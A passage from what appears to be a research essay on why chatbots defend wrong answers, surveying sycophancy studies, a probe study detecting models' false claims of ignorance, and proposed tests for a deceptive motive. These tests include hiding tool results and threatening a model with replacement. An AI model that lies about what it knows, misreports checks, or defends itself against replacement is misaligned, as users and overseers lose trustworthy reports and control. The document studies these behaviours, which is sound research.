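A measure of what the model represents while it writes the defence would settle the question, as long as the measure didn't simply respond to the wording. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *The Geometry of Lies*, although they studied false claims of ignorance. They used cases in which a model answered hazardous questions with "I do not know the answer". Sometimes the model didn't know, and sometimes other tests had shown that it did. For one Llama model, they had 78 lies and 112 honest denials in exactly the same words.

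The researchers gave the model 60 general questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details about real places, and wrote the same denial of knowing the answer into every reply. Because the wording was identical, the average difference in internal activity between the two groups could reflect only whether the model had the answer, not how the reply was worded. A detector based on this difference distinguished lies from identical honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. The researchers' other detectors, built by having models play honest and deceptive characters, mostly responded to the wording.

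Even these methods are far too unreliable to judge a single reply. When the researchers set six detectors to wrongly flag only 1 percent of honest answers, each detector caught fewer than half of the lies on every model.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on defended errors, starting with mistakes that a model makes without anyone planting them and then defends when a user objects. They would compare these with three groups of cases that use the same wording, such as "I have checked, and this is correct". In the first group, the statement would be true. In the second, it would be false, but the model would give the same wrong answer however the researchers asked. The third would come from models like those of Cooney and colleagues, whose working text shows that they are denying something they represent as true.

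If the internal activity during ordinary defences looked like that of models known to be lying, the case for deceit would be much stronger. If it looked like that of models with no better answer, ignorance or misplaced confidence would be more likely. If the activity represented the right answer before the argument, stopped representing it during the argument and did so again afterwards, that would fit the role-play account. The researchers would also have to change the activity and see whether the model then conceded, because a probe can detect something that has no effect on the reply.

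This is somewhat circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To check a lie detector, researchers need examples they know are lies, so they must already have some way of telling what the model believes. A detector that works on lying models whose reasoning is easy to read might miss others. The experiment would also require access to a model's internal activity, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. The four recorded cases left only text or video, so nobody can now apply such a measure to those conversations.

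## How much one defence tells you, and which tests tell you more

Most users can't look inside a model, so they have to judge a defended error from the conversation. What they can learn from one defence depends partly on how common such defences are.

### How often chatbots give way

Early measurements mostly showed chatbots conceding too easily. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants questions from standard tests and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. That figure counts apologies for correct answers, whether or not the model then changed its answer. In one published example, an assistant correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and switched to India.

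Newer models still abandon correct answers when users push back. University College London tested 15 of them on climate science for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, which released the results in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*, every model eventually abandoned some established facts. The models had answered about 90 percent of straightforward questions correctly, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users kept disputing the facts.

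Press accounts differ on what one figure in the UNESCO report means. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* quotes the report as saying that models gave way "eight times out of 10" at the first mild disagreement. If models had abandoned 80 percent of all their correct answers, accuracy should have fallen by about 70 points. IBTimes UK takes the figure to mean that eight in ten switches came at the first mild objection, which fits the smaller fall in accuracy better.

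In these experiments the chatbot was right and the user was wrong, so they test whether it gives up correct answers, not whether it defends errors. A model that gives up correct answers may still defend wrong ones.

Models also differ so much that an average rate for "chatbots" means little. In the data from Alnasser and colleagues, GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 percent of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40 percent, and more capable models weren't consistently firmer. Some models reacted in opposite ways to the same kind of challenge. When users disputed a fact directly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 23 percentage points more often than its average, while the small DeepSeek model kept its claim 25 points less often than its own.

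An experiment on guessing people's ages comes closer to testing how chatbots defend errors. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Brianne Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked which was by a 17-year-old, which by a 28-year-old and which by a 45-year-old. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed who wrote each answer and asked the model to explain its choices. The models blamed the text or the setup in only four explanations, three from DeepSeek V4 and one from GPT-5.6 Sol.

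Some of these sessions contained no error to defend. When Lee presented the answers without any background, 136 of 219 sessions had at least one wrong match. The accuracy figures for the other sessions imply that more than half of the 603 did, so blame followed in at most a little over 1 percent of the sessions with an error. But Lee identified blame by searching for particular phrases, which could miss some of it. Lee also gave the models the correct answers as settled fact and asked for an explanation, which probably makes conceding easier than when a user merely disagrees.

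The concessions weren't very reassuring either. DeepSeek V4 thanked the user in 108 of its 114 explanations and mentioned stereotypes in 68 of them. Yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six models when it saw the answers without background. Brianne Lee concludes that a fluent explanation of an error doesn't indicate how good a model's judgement is.

### What happens when the first answer is wrong

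To measure the defence of errors directly, researchers have to start with answers that a model got wrong. Ook Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, did this with four small, openly available models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and then received the same bare objection that Sharma and colleagues had used. It could write a reply of limited length before it had to give a final answer. On MMLU, a test that covers many academic subjects, three of the models behaved as follows:

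| Model | Longest reply allowed | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 tokens | 12.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 tokens | 43.2% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 tokens | 21.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 tokens | 43.1% | 12.6% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 256 tokens | 27.3% | 16.9% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1,024 tokens | 33.7% | 19.7% |

Even with plenty of room to reason, the models left more than half of their errors uncorrected. Not all of these count as defences, because they include cases where a model switched to another wrong answer. Qwen3-4B therefore defended fewer than 57 percent of its errors.

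When replies were short, much of the apparent stubbornness probably came from a lack of room to find the mistake. A voice chatbot that answers in a few words, as ChatGPT did when Husk disputed its count, may have a similar problem, although OpenAI's voice model is a different kind of system.

*Room to Reconsider* gives another example of an apology that means little. OLMo-2 7B opened 80 percent of its longer replies with a concession, but it corrected only a third of its wrong answers and abandoned a fifth of its right ones.

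Another experiment found worse results from bare objections. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that they made models give up correct answers but did not get them to fix wrong ones, and that simply asking again did not fix wrong answers either. The length of the replies might explain some of the difference, but that is a guess.

Users often have evidence to offer as well as an objection. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) waited until four small models had answered wrongly, then gave them a reference note supporting the right answer. On average across four sets of questions, the models corrected between 54 and 64 percent of their errors. One model corrected only 7 percent of its errors on questions about common misconceptions, while another corrected 90 percent on mathematics problems, where the note was a worked solution.

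Small models quite often keep an error even when the user supplies evidence against it. The figures come from test questions and from models far weaker than today's best commercial chatbots, so they are a poor guide to how often those chatbots defend errors in ordinary use.

### Why firmness is ambiguous

Sharma and colleagues call it a "nuanced question" whether a model should defer to a user who challenges it, since that depends on who is right. By Ook Lee's figures, Qwen3-4B's first answer is right on about 66 of every 100 questions. When someone objects and the model has room for a long reply, it keeps 57 of those right answers and at most 19 of the 34 wrong ones. An answer it keeps is therefore right at least 75 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent before the objection. With short replies, the same calculation gives 67 percent, so the model's firmness is almost no evidence either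 way.

Ook Lee also gives a rule for when objecting raises a model's accuracy. If a is the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, the change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

Objecting to a chatbot's answers raises its accuracy if a, the share it first gets right, is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. The more accurate its first answers are, the more its users need it to stand by them. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the threshold is 76 percent. Alnasser and colleagues' models were right 96 percent of the time on factual questions. A model that accurate would lose about 11 percentage points of accuracy if it corrected and abandoned answers at Qwen3-4B's rates.

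Firmness also matters when the user makes the mistake. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), simulated students and professors mentioned a false statement while asking seven models for study resources or academic papers. The models pushed back in 65 percent of their replies, often indirectly, and 29 percent of all replies mixed pushback with praise or agreement. In a study with 300 people, this kind of ambiguous pushback sometimes failed to correct the false belief. To reduce these failures, a developer would have to make the chatbot blunter, which would also make it sound blunter when it was wrong.

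Tests designed to measure stubbornness can be ambiguous too. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) counts a model as stubborn if it keeps its answer when given a text that contradicts it. The researchers deliberately made those texts false, so a model can score as stubborn for being right. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model uses the text it is given. But the benchmark leaves out cases where the model's first answer was wrong, so it can't measure how often models make the mistake Gemini 3 made when it treated Karpathy's real articles as fake.

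Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, offer a neat solution. They wrote a mock answer for each option of a physics question, inserted one into the conversation as the model's own earlier answer, and had the user object with another. Then they swapped the two. They define stubbornness on a pair of answers x and y as

min(P(keeps x when the user argues for y), P(keeps y when the user argues for x))

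Suppose a model keeps x 90 percent of the time but y only 20 percent of the time. Its stubbornness score is 0.2, because it mostly prefers x. A score near 1 would mean it keeps whichever answer it supposedly gave.

One of their questions asked how fast a basketball is moving at the bottom of a ramp. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting chose the best answer in all 60 replies, whether the conversation credited that answer to the model, to the user or to neither. GPT-4.1 nano spread its choices almost evenly over the three options, as would happen if it ignored the physics and always took the same side. The researchers used only two questions and did not test for statistical significance, but their method can distinguish standing firm from being right.

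### Whether training against caving makes models stubborn

Ma and colleagues tested whether training against caving also makes models resist valid corrections. They trained four models on pairs of replies in which the better reply kept a correct answer under pressure. Llama 3.1 8B then caved 33 percentage points less often on a set of fact-checking questions. But it also became 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when it received a reference note, and 49 points less likely when the user presented the same note as an opinion.

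That was the worst case. For both Llama models and Gemma, the training reduced caving on all four sets of questions, but on three of them it also made the models worse at using evidence in at least one of these two forms. On the remaining set, about little-known people and things, Llama 3.1 improved at both. Qwen3-8B had caved relatively little before the training, which made it cave more. Adding examples of good updating to the training reduced the conflict but didn't remove it.

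Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, found something similar with a gentler correction. They took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, and the user then suggested the right answer while admitting to being unsure. Models that had learned from examples of disagreeing with users accepted 27 to 47 percent of these corrections. The same models without that training, but with an instruction to think step by step, accepted 61 to 75 percent. They report no comparison with models that had neither the training nor the instruction, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the training.

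The models that thought step by step were also very poor at resisting false objections. Models trained with Beigi and colleagues' own method, which rewards each step of reasoning that brings a model closer to the right answer, accepted more valid corrections (65 to 80 percent) and resisted false objections much more often. It would be good to see another group repeat this, but it suggests that stubbornness is a side effect of training that rewards disagreement, and that other training can avoid it.

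Ook Lee's experiments support the same conclusion. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning first, pushing its internal activity towards keeping an answer cut caving from 6.1 percent to zero, but also cut corrections from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. In a separate analysis, a signal that distinguished corrected from uncorrected errors also helped predict caving when replies were short, but not when the model had room to finish its reasoning.

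A chatbot may start defending more of its errors after an update because its developer tried to stop it from giving in when users disagree. This can happen without the chatbot acquiring any aim of winning arguments.

### The arithmetic of a single defence

Suppose that 1 percent of chatbots have a bad motive, and that when a user challenges an error, these chatbots defend it 60 percent of the time and other chatbots 20 percent of the time. (These numbers are invented.) Of 1,000 chatbots, 10 have a bad motive, and 6 of those defend the error. Of the other 990, 198 defend it. So only about 3 percent of the 204 chatbots that defend the error have a bad motive.

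The likelihood ratio is 3, which roughly triples a low starting probability but still leaves it low. Someone who started at 20 percent would end at 43 percent. Two people can therefore agree about how much a transcript shows and still disagree about the chatbot.

The 20 percent figure for other chatbots may well be too low. Qwen3-4B, with long replies, left 57 percent of its errors uncorrected after a bare objection. If ordinary chatbots defended errors that often, and a chatbot with a bad motive defended every error, one defence would raise the probability of a bad motive from 1 percent to only about 1.7 percent.

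The figure of 60 percent is doubtful for a different reason, because it depends on the assumption that a chatbot with a bad motive usually argues. A system that wanted people to keep trusting it would often do better to concede, especially when the user can check the facts. Suppose such a system defends only 10 percent of its errors. The likelihood ratio is then 10 divided by 20, or 0.5, and a defence lowers the probability of a bad motive from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. A concession would raise it only to 1.1 percent, which is too small an increase to justify distrusting chatbots that admit mistakes.

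Whether a defence counts for or against a bad motive therefore depends on the motive. If half of the badly motivated chatbots wanted to win arguments and half wanted to keep people's trust, they would defend 35 percent of their errors on average. One defence would raise the probability of a bad motive from 1 percent to 1.7 percent.

A published screenshot is weaker evidence than a user's own experience, because people share the most outrageous examples. A chatbot that defends an error in one conversation out of 10,000 will do so about 100 times in a million conversations. Under any of the four explanations, a popular chatbot would almost certainly produce a few that people would share. The screenshot shows that the chatbot can behave this way, but it does little to help us choose between the explanations.

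Repeated defences from the same chatbot may add little evidence of a bad motive, because they may not be independent. Five independent defences, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the probability of a bad motive from 1 percent to 71. But the 20 percent could mean that a fifth of ordinary chatbots defend every error because their training made them stubborn, rather than that every ordinary chatbot defends one error in five. If 60 percent of the badly motivated chatbots also defend every error, five defences leave the probability at 3 percent, the same as after one. To learn more, the user has to change something that affects a stubborn chatbot and a badly motivated one differently.

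### Five tests and what each view predicts

After a chatbot has defended a false claim, a tester could change the conversation in five ways. The table shows what should happen under each explanation, assuming that a chatbot with a bad motive aims to look right and has the right answer available.

| What the tester does | Bad motive | Misplaced confidence | Argumentative character | Indifference to truth |
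|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again in a new session | Gives the right answer, having nothing to defend | Repeats the error if its knowledge is outdated, but may not if it had favoured its own earlier answer | Usually gives the right answer | Gives varying answers |
| Credits the false answer to another system | Concedes | Concedes if it had favoured its own answer, otherwise still defends | Usually concedes | Gives whichever reply fits the new conversation |
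| Provides a checking tool | Avoids it, or misreports results the user can't see | Uses it and concedes | Depends on the character | May claim a check it never made |
| Describes a different character | Keeps defending, in a different tone | Keeps defending, in a different tone | Defends much more or much less | Changes true and false claims alike to suit the part |
| Changes what an admission costs the system | Defends when admitting is costly and concedes when it pays | Doesn't change | Changes if the character would care | Changes only as the new wording suggests |

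The easiest test is to ask the same question in a new session, which any user can do several times. If the chatbot gives the same wrong answer every time, that suggests a lasting false belief. A right answer is harder to interpret because it is consistent with several explanations.

**Crediting the answer to someone else** is a test with a similar weakness. Kumaran and colleagues tried it, but their result fits both misplaced confidence and a bad motive. Dunlap and colleagues ran a looser version, in which swapping the two answers also changed what the user argued for. GPT-5's consistent choice suggests that who gave which answer may hardly matter when a model can solve the problem.

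A checking tool settled the dispute between Karpathy and Gemini 3. Ma and colleagues didn't use a tool, but they varied who the evidence seemed to come from. When they introduced a note with "I think" instead of "Here is a reference note", the average share of errors corrected fell by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. On the fact-checking questions alone, Qwen3-8B's share fell from 81 to 46 percent. This effect may help explain why Gemini 3 accepted its own search results after rejecting Karpathy's documents. Giving less weight to a user's opinion than to a reference is often sensible, so the difference isn't a sign of a bad motive.

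To test for a motive, the tester would have to show the tool's results to the user in some conversations and hide them in others. A chatbot that wants to look right has to admit its error when the user can see the results. If it misreported the results much more often when they were hidden, simple overconfidence would be a poor explanation.

Giving the model **a different character** should make a large difference if the role-play account is right. Ook Lee told Qwen3-4B in its system prompt not to change its answer without a reason. With short replies, this had no measurable effect. The model abandoned 7.3 percent of its right answers with the instruction and 7.9 percent without it, and corrected 14.2 percent of its wrong answers with it and 13.4 percent without it. But this tested an instruction about one habit, not a whole character, and the short replies gave the model little room to act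 on it.

**Changing the stakes** is the most direct test of motive. The tester could state in the system prompt that the developer will replace any model that admits an error, and in other conversations that it will replace any model that refuses to. The model might treat either statement as an instruction, or as the start of a story about an AI fighting for survival. The tester should therefore repeat the test with several characters and include questions that the model answered correctly. A model that aims to protect itself should switch from arguing to conceding when conceding becomes safer, whichever character it plays. If the threat changes the model's behaviour only when it plays dramatic characters, role-play is the better explanation.

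A test like this could be much more informative than another defence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 percent of badly motivated systems would show the full pattern and only 5 percent of others would. The likelihood ratio would be 16, so a positive result would raise the probability of a bad motive from 1 percent to about 14 percent. That is still too low to conclude that the system has a bad motive, but it would justify a much closer investigation.

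### The recorded cases

Nobody can now run these tests on the systems in the four cases, but a few of them happened by accident.

Karpathy's search tool gives the clearest result. Gemini 3 used it and conceded, as we would expect if its confidence was misplaced. A schemer might have done the same, because Karpathy could see that the search was on and already knew the date. But Gemini 3 also expressed doubts about the date in its working text for Alice Blair, which counts somewhat against scheming.

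Willison's requests for the Varghese case resemble the new-session test. ChatGPT sometimes invented a summary and sometimes admitted ignorance, which suggests that it had no settled belief that the case was real. The indifference view predicts this variation best. A system hiding its knowledge could have produced the same mixture, but it is hard to see what it would have gained by admitting ignorance only some of the time.

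For Bing Chat, the nearest thing to a new session is the start of the same conversation, when it gave the right date. That leaves three possible explanations: it favoured its earlier claim about the film, it slipped into an argumentative character, or it wanted to look right. It readily conceded the point about its lost memories, which fits a change of character better than a steady wish to look right, but this comparison is much looser than a proper test.

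ChatGPT's voice mode had no settled wrong answer either, since its count of the e's in "seventeen" changed between conversations. That fits either indifference or a guess the model stuck to because it had already made it. OpenAI could test these explanations by having the voice model consult a stronger one whenever a user objects. If the stronger model counted four and the voice model still said three, lack of access to the right answer could no longer explain the defence.
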